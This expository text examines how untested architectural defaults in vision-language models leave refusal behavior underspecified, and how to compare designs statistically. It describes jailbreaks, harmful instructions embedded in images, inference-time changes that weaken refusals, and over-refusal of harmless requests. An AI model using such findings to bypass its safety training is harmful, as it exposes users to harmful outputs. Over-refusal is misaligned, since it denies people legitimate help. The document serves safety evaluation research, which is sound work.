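# Architectural Defaults and Underspecified Safety Behavior in AI Models

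## What architectural defaults are and how they leave safety behavior underspecified

An architectural default is a design setting in an AI model that its builders adopt out of habit, for convenience, or for a small gain on a benchmark (a standard set of scored questions), and rarely test for its effect on safety. Examples are the layer of the image-processing network from which a model takes image features, the component that passes those features to the language model, the method for cutting up large images, and the program that splits text into units. Builders compare designs on benchmarks, and two designs are benchmark-equivalent if their scores fall within a margin the builders fixed in advance. Benchmark-equivalent designs may still differ in safety behavior, which includes which harmful requests they refuse, which harmless ones they refuse by mistake, and how they fail under attack.

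Most of the settings at issue belong to vision-language models, which are language models that also take images. In *What matters when building vision-language models?*, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) observed that critical design decisions for these models "are often not justified". They worried that this hinders progress, because without controlled comparisons nobody can tell which choice improved a model. But a setting that no one has justified for performance is unlikely to have a safety justification either.

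### From image to answer

The usual template is LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), an open model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it by joining two existing networks, an image encoder and a chatbot, with a single trainable matrix. Six months later, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5, a modest revision. *Parameter Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision Language Models* (2025) lists Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision among the models that adopted this design, although Llama 3.2 Vision departs from it by adding layers inside the language model.

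Suppose a user sends LLaVA-1.5 a 1,200-by-800-pixel photograph of cleaning products on a shelf and asks which products should never be mixed.

The picture must first become a square of 336 by 336 pixels, the highest resolution the encoder's makers offered. Cropping to the middle would remove a third of the width. Adding blank bars above and below keeps the whole picture but shrinks it to 336 by 224. The copy of the LLaVA-1.5 training script on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face adds the bars. Users of Hugging Face's own software library have to turn this padding on to match the original implementation, according to its documentation page *LLaVa*, so the two codebases have different defaults.

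Tiling is the alternative for large images. In a high-resolution variant, Liu and colleagues cut each image into as many as six tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, encoded each tile separately, and appended a shrunken copy of the whole image for context. The shelf would fill a grid three tiles wide and two high. Someone had to choose the tile size, the maximum number of tiles and whether to include the shrunken copy.

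The image then goes to the vision encoder, a network that turns it into a grid of feature vectors. LLaVA uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP divides the 336-pixel square into 24 rows of 24 patches, for a total of 576. In this example, a third of the patches show only blank bar. CLIP represents each patch by 1,024 numbers and updates those numbers in each of its 24 layers.

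Any of those layers would supply a grid of the right shape, so the builder has to choose one. Liu and colleagues compared the last layer with the second-to-last on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The last layer gave 89.96% accuracy and the second-to-last 90.92%, a difference of about 41 answers on a test set of 4,241 questions. They reported a single figure for each layer, with no spread over repeated runs. They hypothesized that the last layer holds more global, abstract properties of the image and the second-to-last more local detail. The Hugging Face library now uses the second-to-last layer by default. In a copy of the LLaVA training code on Hugging Face, however, the default is the last layer, and the LLaVA-1.5 script overrides it. Anyone who ran that code without the script's settings would train a different architecture without having decided to.

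The projector then maps the encoder's features into the language model's input space. In *X-LLaVA* (2024), it converts 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers each. In the original LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix *W*, so the language model received *H* = *WZ* for image features *Z*. Liu and colleagues kept it that simple so they could iterate quickly on data experiments, and they left more elaborate designs to future work. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer network, which raised the score on GQA, a visual question-answering benchmark, from 46.8 to 47.3, and on MM-Vet, which grades open-ended visual conversation, from 26.3 to 27.8.

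Meanwhile, the tokenizer splits the typed question into tokens, the units that the language model reads. It normally produces one particular split for a given text, called the canonical tokenization, though the same vocabulary usually permits many others. Builders of vision-language models seldom choose the tokenizer, because it comes with the language model. The image vectors replace a marker in the text, and the language model processes the result as a single sequence.

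Liu and colleagues tried several candidates for the language model, including Vicuna v1.5, a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 tuned on conversations users shared from ChatGPT, and LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's own assistant. Vicuna v1.5 did best overall and became the default, though the two scored almost the same on one benchmark, MMBench. Vicuna had only learned to imitate example conversations, whereas Meta had trained LLaMA-2-Chat further on human judgments of its answers, a common way of teaching refusal. A builder who looked only at MMBench would have had no reason to prefer either model, and none of the twelve benchmarks in the LLaVA-1.5 evaluation tests whether a model refuses a harmful request.

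The language model writes its answer one token at a time, each conditioned on the image, the question and the tokens so far. This step also has a setting, the rule for choosing a token from the model's probabilities. Liu and colleagues always chose the most probable token to make their results reproducible.

### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training, a language model continues any text it is given, whatever the subject. It learns to refuse later, during safety training. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to answer harmful requests with suitable refusals, using examples of both. The other main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) describes for LLaVA-1.5.

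It needs a reward model first. People compare two responses to the same prompt *x* and mark one as better. The reward model, which gives every response a score *r*, learns to minimize

−log σ( *r*(*x*, better) − *r*(*x*, worse) ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the better response outscores the worse one by a wide margin. Bachu and colleagues used a public dataset of 160,000 prompts with such preferences.

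The vision-language model then answers harmful questions, each paired with a harmless image, and an optimizer shifts its weights toward answers that earn a higher value of

*R* = *r*(*x*, *y*) − η · KL,

where *y* is the answer and KL measures how far the model has drifted from its state before this training. The constant η sets the price of drifting. It keeps the model from becoming useless at everything else while it learns to decline.

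All of those answers depend on image vectors that came from the second-to-last encoder layer through one particular projector, and Bachu and colleagues kept both the encoder and the projector frozen. Training therefore directly constrains the language model's response only to vectors of that kind. When Bachu and colleagues fed features from other layers into finished models, harmful answers became more likely. They made this change at inference time, so the models had never trained with it. A model built to use another layer from the start would go through safety training on that layer's features and might refuse just as reliably. The experiment shows that refusal can depend on the configuration in which a model learned it, but it doesn't show that one layer makes a model safer than another.

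LLaVA-1.5 as released had even less training that connected its refusals to images. None of the ten sources of its 665,000 instruction examples is a safety dataset. Its refusals most likely come from Vicuna and from 40,000 text conversations in the training data, in which ChatGPT may sometimes have declined a request. The projector was trained first on captions and then on visual instructions. Its weights determine where image vectors fall relative to the text on which the model learned to refuse, and neither training stage rewards positions that keep refusals intact.

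*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a book on vision-language models, attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behavior to its instruction tuning and little to architectural complexity. That is plausible for the model's capabilities. But when the tuning data don't cover a situation, something else has to determine the model's behavior, and the architecture is one candidate.

### Many models that fit equally well

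D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this situation a precise form. A training pipeline takes data from a distribution *P* and returns a predictor *f* from a class *F* of possible predictors. It looks for low risk, the average loss on data from *P*:

Risk(*f*) = E[ loss( *f*(*X*), *Y* ) ].

The developers then test the result on held-out data, which are fresh examples from the same distribution. Let *F*\* be the set of predictors whose risk is nearly as low as possible. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many of the predictors in *F*\*. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently on inputs unlike those in *P*. Because the pipeline selects only for low risk, it returns an arbitrary member of *F*\*, which may not be well-behaved even if *F*\* contains one that is.

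A model with two inputs can illustrate underspecification. Let *x*₁ be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let *x*₂ be 1 if the request contains alarming words and 0 if it does not. The model computes a refusal score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, which should be 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. In the training data, every harmful request uses alarming words and no harmless request does, so *x*₁ = *x*₂. The score on any training example is then (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*x*₁, and every pair of weights that sums to one fits the data perfectly.

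| Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Error on training and held-out data | Score for a harmful request in mild words | Score for a harmless request in alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first model is the one its developers wanted. The last answers politely worded harmful requests and refuses someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer process. In general, if two models' first weights differ by *d*, their outputs differ by *d*(*x*₁ − *x*₂), which is zero whenever the features agree. A larger held-out set would not distinguish the models, because the features agree there too. A single training example in which the features differ would determine the weights. For instance, a harmful request in mild words, labeled 1, forces *w*₁ = 1.

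The solution that training reaches depends on the starting weights. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. Because the inputs are equal, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference never changes. A run that starts at (*a*, *b*) ends with *w*₁ = (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. The starting point is usually random, so chance determines how much the model relies on harm and how much on vocabulary. The starting point can also matter outside toy models. D'Amour and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to the early weeks of an outbreak, and the forecast peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on where the fitting started.

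A structural failure differs from underspecification in that the training data themselves reward the wrong behavior, so the predictor with the lowest risk is a bad one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn on the lesions they already thought cancerous. The ink did predict the label, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. In the toy case, suppose that the training set does include politely worded harmful requests, but that careless annotators judged by vocabulary and labeled them 0. Then only (0, 1) fits, every run reaches it regardless of starting point, and the fix is better labels. With an underspecified pipeline, some runs produce acceptable results and others don't, and developers can add a constraint that selects the acceptable ones without giving up held-out performance.

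### When the architecture is one of the arbitrary choices

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification for a fixed class *F*. They had in mind arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the weight initialization scheme and the step-size schedule, though one of their experiments, on hospital records, also mixed three types of network unit. Studying architectural defaults requires letting the class vary, so that each candidate design *a* has its own class *F*ₐ. The builder accepts any design and trained model whose benchmark score falls within a margin ε of the best. If that larger set contains models that refuse differently, the selection criteria leave refusal underspecified, and the architecture helps determine it.

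The toy model shows how this can happen with no randomness at all. Let a designer multiply the second feature by a constant *c* before the model receives it, and let training start from zero. The model can represent exactly the same functions as before, since a smaller weight can always undo the scaling. But gradient descent now moves faster along the enlarged feature, and the run ends with effective weights

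*w*₁ = 1/(1 + *c*²) and *w*₂ = *c*²/(1 + *c*²).

These are 0.1 and 0.9 with *c* = 3, and 0.9 and 0.1 with *c* = 1/3. Both designs fit the data perfectly. If the system refuses whenever the score exceeds one half, the design with *c* = 3 answers the politely worded harmful request and the design with *c* = 1/3 refuses it.

This complicates the test for structural failure. If someone trained the first design a hundred times from slightly different starting points near zero, it would fail in the same way every time. They might well blame the data, even though the data are compatible with a good model. Uniform failure across seeds is evidence of a problem with the data only if it persists when the design changes too.

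Extending the idea from seeds to architectural defaults strains it in two places. Nobody could have a reason to prefer one seed over another, but an engineer may have an excellent reason to choose a particular projector. The choice is arbitrary only with respect to refusal, which played no part in it. That makes a bad default easier to correct than an unlucky seed. A default is also more consequential because it passes to every model that copies the design, while a seed affects only one.

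The other, more serious strain is that equal benchmark scores do not guarantee equal risk. The benchmarks for LLaVA-1.5 are not a random sample held out from its training mix, which included training images from some of the benchmarks and no data from others. Two designs could therefore tie on the benchmarks even if one had learned the training data, including the safety examples, less well. A gap in refusals between them would then be ordinary poor fit, which would show up in the loss on held-out safety data. The equivalence margin also matters. On ScienceQA, LLaVA's last and second-to-last layers are equivalent with a margin of one point but not with a margin of half a point, so the margin has to be fixed before anyone sees the results.

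Statisticians have older terms for much of this. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) recounts that in 2001 Leo Breiman retrained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He named the effect after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all models in a given class whose error is within ε of that of a satisfactory reference model. This set is closely related to *F*\*, and the choice of ε depends on the application. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing all its members is generally intractable, so researchers sample from it or search it for models with a property they want.

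This literature already covers models built with different recipes. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) uses the term "procedural multiplicity" for different choices along the model-building pipeline that can lead to equally good models. The choice of a projector or a tokenizer fits this description.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when such models disagree about individual cases. Underspecification research focuses mainly on inputs unlike the training data, but models can also disagree on ordinary ones. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes ways to reduce the disagreement, such as finding pairs of models that differ around a given input and correcting the more biased predictions. The usual summary of refusal behavior is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as judged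 by a person or another model. Given the same hundred harmful requests, two designs may each answer five, with none in common, so that their attack success rates are identical even though they disagree about ten requests.

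## How to compare two designs on benchmarks and stress tests

A tester who claims that an architectural default leaves refusal underspecified needs evidence both that the designs perform equivalently on benchmarks and that they refuse differently.

### When two scores count as equal

A builder who finds no significant difference between two designs' benchmark scores cannot conclude that the designs are interchangeable, because a significance test can only provide evidence of a difference. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out, a non-significant result is consistent with equivalence, but also with a test that has too little power, meaning too few questions to detect a real difference. With only ten questions, the test would find no significant difference between almost any two models.

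Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on whoever says that the designs are equal. Before seeing the results, the builder declares a margin, the largest gap they would ignore. The standard procedure then uses two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out that design A leads by the margin or more and the other to rule out that it trails by the margin or more. If each test has a 5% error rate, passing both is equivalent to the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lying inside the margin.

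Say that design A answers 77.0% of 2,000 questions correctly, design B answers 76.5% of another 2,000, and the margin is 2 points. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √( 0.770 × 0.230 / 2,000 + 0.765 × 0.235 / 2,000 ) = 1.34 points.

The 90% interval is 0.5 ± 1.645 × 1.34, or about −1.7 to 2.7 points. The difference is far from significant, but the designs fail the equivalence test because the data are compatible with A leading by more than 2 points. With 20,000 questions each, the same scores give an interval of about −0.2 to 1.2 points, and the designs pass.

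Builders normally give both designs the same questions, which allows a more precise, paired test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference on each question, so that difficulty common to both models cancels out. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error is then roughly √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions and *d* is the share that exactly one design gets right. If the two designs disagree on 12% of the same 2,000 questions, the interval shrinks to about −0.8 to 1.8 points, and the designs pass. If they disagree on 25%, it runs from about −1.3 to 2.3 points, and they fail.

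The number of questions a builder needs therefore depends on how often the designs disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the formula

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²

for a margin *m* and an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. With *d* at 12% and a 2-point margin, that comes to 1,855 questions, and halving the margin quadruples the number. The 12% is the median disagreement in 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, in which one model was usually a compressed copy of the other. Designs trained separately probably disagree more often and need more questions.

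Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model matches its original. None of the 16 eligible claims stated a numerical margin in advance. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points and all were within its 10-point equivalence margin. The choice of margin can also determine whether two designs count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differed in how they route each token to specialized subnetworks. Five of the ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the training loss, and all ten were with a margin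 of 0.03.

Refusal needs its own margin, because a two-point difference that may be negligible on a science quiz can matter for attack success rate. With a 2-point margin, a rise from 1% to 2.9% would count as no change, although the model now answers nearly three times as many harmful requests.

The standard error needs a further correction when questions come in groups. Miller's example is a math benchmark that repeats each question in many languages. A model that fails a question in French will often fail it in German too, so the translations are not independent. The corrected standard error was nearly twice the one calculated as if they were. A safety test with 200 requests, each given in ten languages, also carries less information than one with 2,000 separate requests.

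Choosing tokens at random adds another kind of noise, because a model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. Averaging several tries reduces this noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), it lowers the standard error of a paired comparison on a 164-question test from about 4 points to 1 or 2. Miller advises against making the model less random just to remove this noise, since that changes the behavior under study.

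### Retraining, altering a finished model, and comparing model families

A gap in refusal between two models can mean quite different things depending on how the two models came about.

The best evidence about a default comes from retraining the model with the alternative setting while keeping the data, the training stages and everything else the same. If the gap between the two models' scores exceeds run-to-run variation, the setting caused it, at least within that training recipe. How far the result applies also depends on where the retraining starts. If the builder swaps the projector and trains only the new one, the language model's safety training never involved the new projector's vectors. The result then applies to that shortened recipe and may not hold for a model that went through safety training with the new projector in place.

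Changing a setting in a finished model, without changing its weights, takes much less compute than training a model with the other setting. Bachu and colleagues did this with encoder layers. Part of any damage then comes from the mismatch between training and use, so the result can't show how a model trained with the other setting would behave. For some settings, though, the inference-time result is the one that matters, because operators often compress a model after training, or run it in a software library that pads images differently, and their users get the mismatched version.

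Comparisons of unrelated model families are the most common and the hardest to interpret. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, found that one version of Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while Qwen and LLaMA models refused around 22–33% in most languages. Architecture may influence refusal, as *IndicSafe* suggests, but these models also differ in training data, safety training and coverage of Punjabi, and any of those could explain the gap. Such a comparison can help someone choose a model to deploy or decide which settings are worth a retraining experiment.

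Supporting a claim about the architecture takes several training runs with each setting. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, which is one trained model, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the data and the training method. Retraining only once with each setting compares two artifacts, which is not enough to support a claim about the procedures.

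### Contracts and the tests that check them

D'Amour and colleagues test models against behavioral contracts, an idea they take from Jacovi and colleagues. A contract states explicitly how a model should behave, precisely enough for a test to show that the model violates it. "The model refuses harmful requests" is too vague, but a safety contract might require that the refusal rate for a fixed set of harmful requests differ by no more than 3 percentage points between English and Swahili. An ordinary held-out test checks a narrow contract about average performance on more data of the same kind. To check contracts like the one on refusal rates, D'Amour and colleagues use three types of stress test.

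**Stratified tests** divide a test set by some feature and score each part separately. A safety test might, for example, compare refusal rates across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human annotators, found that safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training.

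To compare two designs, a tester has to compare how much each one's refusal rate changes across conditions such as language. If both refuse 10 points less often in Swahili, the language is a problem but the design isn't responsible. If one drops by 4 points and the other by 14, the design may be responsible. The strata also need careful definition. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested mixed-language prompts and recommends recording the language of each component, because a list of the languages in a prompt doesn't show which part was in which. Refusal rates near 100% also leave little room for differences to appear. In the same paper, GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of requests in all nine configurations.

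**Shifted tests** measure average performance on inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. A tester could take harmful requests paired with ordinary photographs, replace these with very tall screenshots of the same content, and measure the refusal rate again. Two designs that split large images differently would pass different vectors to the language model, even if they had been indistinguishable on normal-sized photographs.

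An average can stay constant while individual responses change, so **contrastive tests** compare a model's responses to matched versions of each input. For example, a tester can give the model a request as typed text and then as a picture of the same words. The model should refuse both or neither. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), the typed prompt is always "Describe the image", and the real instruction appears in the picture. Some pictures contain a dangerous request and others a harmless one, such as how to make a cake, so the benchmark also tests whether a model refuses any picture of instructions. It repeats the test with slightly altered images to check whether the response is consistent.

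Models vary widely on tests like these. When *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) presented harmful requests as pictures of text alongside a neutral typed instruction, refusal rates ranged from 61% to 100%. When the harmful requests were typed directly, five of its ten models refused more than 90% of the time whether the accompanying image was harmful, blank or missing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, however, fell from 90.7% with no image to 76.9% with a harmful one.

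*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate by 27.6 points but lowered MiMo-VL's. In three of the five models studied, the effect was already present in the model's internal state before it wrote the first token of its answer. A blank image contains no information about whether a request is harmful, so no reasonable specification would let it change the refusal rate. However, these comparisons are all between model families, so they don't show which part of each design or training recipe is responsible.

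### The protocol of D'Amour and colleagues

D'Amour and colleagues test whether a pipeline is underspecified by retraining the model several times, each time changing something that should not matter, usually the random seed. They confirm that the resulting models perform almost equally well on held-out data, then run the stress tests.

If models' scores on the stress tests vary, researchers check whether the variation is meaningful. They compare its size with the variation in held-out scores or with the gaps between published models. They also check whether held-out scores predict stress-test scores. If so, the models were not really equivalent, and a builder could have picked the one with the best held-out score. And they look for signs that the models differ systematically, because a small test set produces some variation by chance.

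Their study of image classifiers shows what the protocol can detect. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, changing only the seed. They also ran 30 fine-tunings of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, varying the seed and the method of setting the initial weights. One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies corruptions such as pixelation and blur to the ordinary test images. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses.

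| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The averages alone don't reveal underspecification. Every ResNet-50 did badly on ObjectNet to nearly the same degree, so choosing a different seed would gain almost nothing. The uniform drop may reflect a structural failure, a limit of the design, or harder images.

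On pixelated images, a ResNet-50 one standard deviation above the mean scores almost 5 points higher than one a standard deviation below it, even though the two have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. The same training recipe can therefore produce a model that handles pixelated images better without losing ordinary accuracy, which is why D'Amour and colleagues treat spread between models as the sign of underspecification.

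The other checks mostly support this reading. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on the corrupted ones. Accuracy varied much less between models on ObjectNet, so D'Amour and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the variation by simulating errors that fell at random among the models. Chance was unlikely to explain the variation on ObjectNet (*p* = 0.002 for ResNet-50) but could explain it on ordinary ImageNet (*p* = 0.203).

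A second case study is more relevant to architectural defaults because it varied part of the network as well as the seed. The model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using hospital records from a dataset of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients. D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next, and trained five models with each. On held-out data, the 15 models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found.

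The models' predictions were supposed to depend on the patient's physiology, not on hospital routine. Staff usually take blood in the morning and order extra tests at other hours for patients who worry them, so the timing of a test is a clue to the patient's condition. The stress test shifted the recorded time of day, and a harder version also removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between models, depending on both the recurrent unit and the seed. Two models with the same kind of unit reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other. In a preliminary experiment, a model that never received the time of day did just as well on held-out data, so good performance there did not require that information.

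The kidney study is a useful precedent for auditing a default, but it has two gaps. D'Amour and colleagues pooled models with different recurrent units in one ensemble because they wanted to show that the spread existed. An audit would have to separate the effect of the unit from that of the seed. D'Amour and colleagues also called the range of held-out scores tightly constrained without testing it against a numerical margin. With a margin of one point, some of the 15 models would not count as equivalent.

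### Later refinements

Some of the spread in test scores between runs doesn't reflect real differences in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. Jordan then split the test images in half. The top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage was almost entirely luck with particular images.

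Jordan derived a correction that removes this luck. If *eᵢ* is the share of runs that get test item *i* wrong, and *n* is the number of items, then

true variance ≈ observed variance between runs − (1/*n*²) Σ *eᵢ*(1 − *eᵢ*).

For CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation of 0.15 points shrank to 0.033. The same logic applies to refusals. If every model a recipe produces has an independent 90% chance of refusing each of 500 harmful requests, the models' refusal rates will have a standard deviation of 1.3 points even though no model is safer than another.

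Jordan's results on shifted data support the case for underspecification. Across 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the corrected standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. The real differences between runs therefore appeared mainly on data unlike the training data, and Jordan could not explain why. One exception was a large version of the language model BERT, whose fine-tuning was so unstable that the corrected figure reached 2.08 points on ordinary data.

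Sellam and colleagues, including D'Amour, turned the protocol into a method for comparing procedures. They released 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Their Multi-Bootstrap randomly samples both the trained models and the test items, allowing repeats in each, then computes the average score, and does this many times. The spread of those averages reflects the uncertainty from having a limited number of training runs and test items.

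When an experiment modifies existing models, researchers can pair each modified model with its original, which makes the comparison more precise. They usually can't do this with a new architecture, because its weights have no counterpart in the old one. In that case, Sellam and colleagues treat the two sets of runs as independent, which should be conservative. Researchers can still test both designs on the same questions.

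Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, studied what happens when researchers train each design only once. They added the variance between seeds to the usual formula:

SE² = SE²(questions) + δ²(A) + δ²(B),

where δ is the standard deviation between runs. In the example of 77.0% against 76.5% with 20,000 questions each, setting δ to 1 point widens the interval from (−0.2, 1.2) to about (−1.9, 2.9). The designs no longer pass with a 2-point margin, and no number of extra questions would change that, since the two seed terms alone contribute 2.3 points in each direction. Only more training runs would help.

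But Jordan's correction affects which value of δ to use. Sanchez and colleagues took their estimates from medical-imaging studies with between 16 and 188 test cases. Much of the variation between runs in those studies may be luck with particular cases, which the first term already covers, and they acknowledge that their estimates may be too high for large test sets. The extra terms would hardly matter with a δ like the one Jordan found on ordinary ImageNet, but they would dominate with one like that of the unstable BERT models, so a builder has to measure δ for the recipe and test at hand.

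*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) attempts to measure underspecification directly. It defines the degree of underspecification as the volume of the largest set of models that fit the training and validation data about equally well but make different predictions on other data, divided by the volume of all models in the class. This ratio is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict, but it is less suited to comparing architectures, because each design has its own class of models and ratios from different classes are hard to compare.

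Even with better statistics, varying seeds explores only a small part of what a pipeline could produce, so D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as a conservative indicator. A default can also push every run in the same direction, as the rescaled feature did in the toy model. D'Amour and colleagues also found that results on different stress tests were often only weakly correlated, so a design that passes a test of refusal across languages may still fail one that uses pictures of text. They favor developing better ways to build tests around each application's needs over standardizing on particular benchmarks. That makes sense for a developer who knows the application, although it will make results from different developers harder to compare.

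### When the judge creates or hides the difference

A benchmark with multiple-choice questions has an answer key. Refusal tests rely on a judge to decide whether each response is a refusal, a harmful answer or something else, and the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, worked out the consequences for attack success rates. Let α be the true rate. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

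TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This can happen if the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first system, and rates of 76% and 16% on the second. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, and reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

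Judge errors can also hide a real difference between designs. Suppose the true attack success rate is 30% against design A and 20% against design B. If the judge has a TPR of 90% on both but an FPR of 10% on A and 20% on B, the measured rate is 34% for both designs. Even when the judge's error rates are the same on both designs, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a true gap of 3 points is measured as 1.8, so an unreliable judge makes it easier to pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin.

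An automatic judge may well have different error rates on two designs, because the style of a response affects the judge's verdict as well as the content. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. Error rates can also vary by language. *AfriGuard* (2026) ran two automatic judges on the same responses in ten African languages. Measured refusal rates for unsafe prompts were low in most of the languages with the first judge and higher with the second, perhaps partly because the second could process longer inputs, which the first cut off. A stratified test that used only the first judge would have overstated how much worse the models behave in those languages.

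The remedy is to have people label a sample of responses from each design, and from each language or image format in the test, and to estimate TPR and FPR separately for each. The true rate is (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), with extra uncertainty because TPR and FPR are estimates. Both designs must also be tested with the same number of tries. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so a rate that counts the best of many tries is not comparable with one that counts a single try.

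Harmless prompts in a test set can also distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found that many were innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Suppose a quarter of the prompts in a test set are harmless. A design that answers only those prompts has a measured attack success rate of 25%, while a design that refuses everything scores zero. The second looks much safer, but the two differ only in over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

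Over-refusal can also go unnoticed. Two designs that each answer 5% of harmful requests have the same attack success rate, even if one also refuses a third of harmless questions about medication. A test of refusal therefore needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, with a separate score and margin.

A vision-language design that cannot read the words in a picture will not carry out a harmful instruction written there, and a judge that only looks for harmful content will count this as safe behavior. The same design might comply if someone typed the request. Asking each design to transcribe the pictures first would show whether it could read the instructions it did not follow.

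## How much safety behavior varies between identical training runs

Suppose a builder trains one model with each of two projectors, and the second model answers harmful requests at a rate 4 percentage points higher. The projector may have caused the difference, but training involves chance, so two models with the same projector would also differ. If they typically differ by 4 points, the comparison is not evidence that the choice of projector matters.

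Chance affects the result of training at several stages, and the model's output afterward. The pretraining seed sets the language model's starting weights and the order in which it reads its training text. Another seed orders the examples in safety training. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that can change from run to run, which changes the rounding, so two runs with the same seed can still produce different weights. A finished model also usually picks its words at random. The sources of chance that matter for an architectural default depend on where retraining starts. A new tokenizer normally requires a new pretraining run, while a builder can attach a new projector to an existing language model.

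### An experiment with 150 models

Pretraining is expensive, so earlier studies of refusal had mostly varied the later stages. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) also varied the pretraining run in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models built from 25 data recipes, each consisting of a body of text and the rules for filtering, deduplicating and mixing it. For each recipe, they took three 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining seed.

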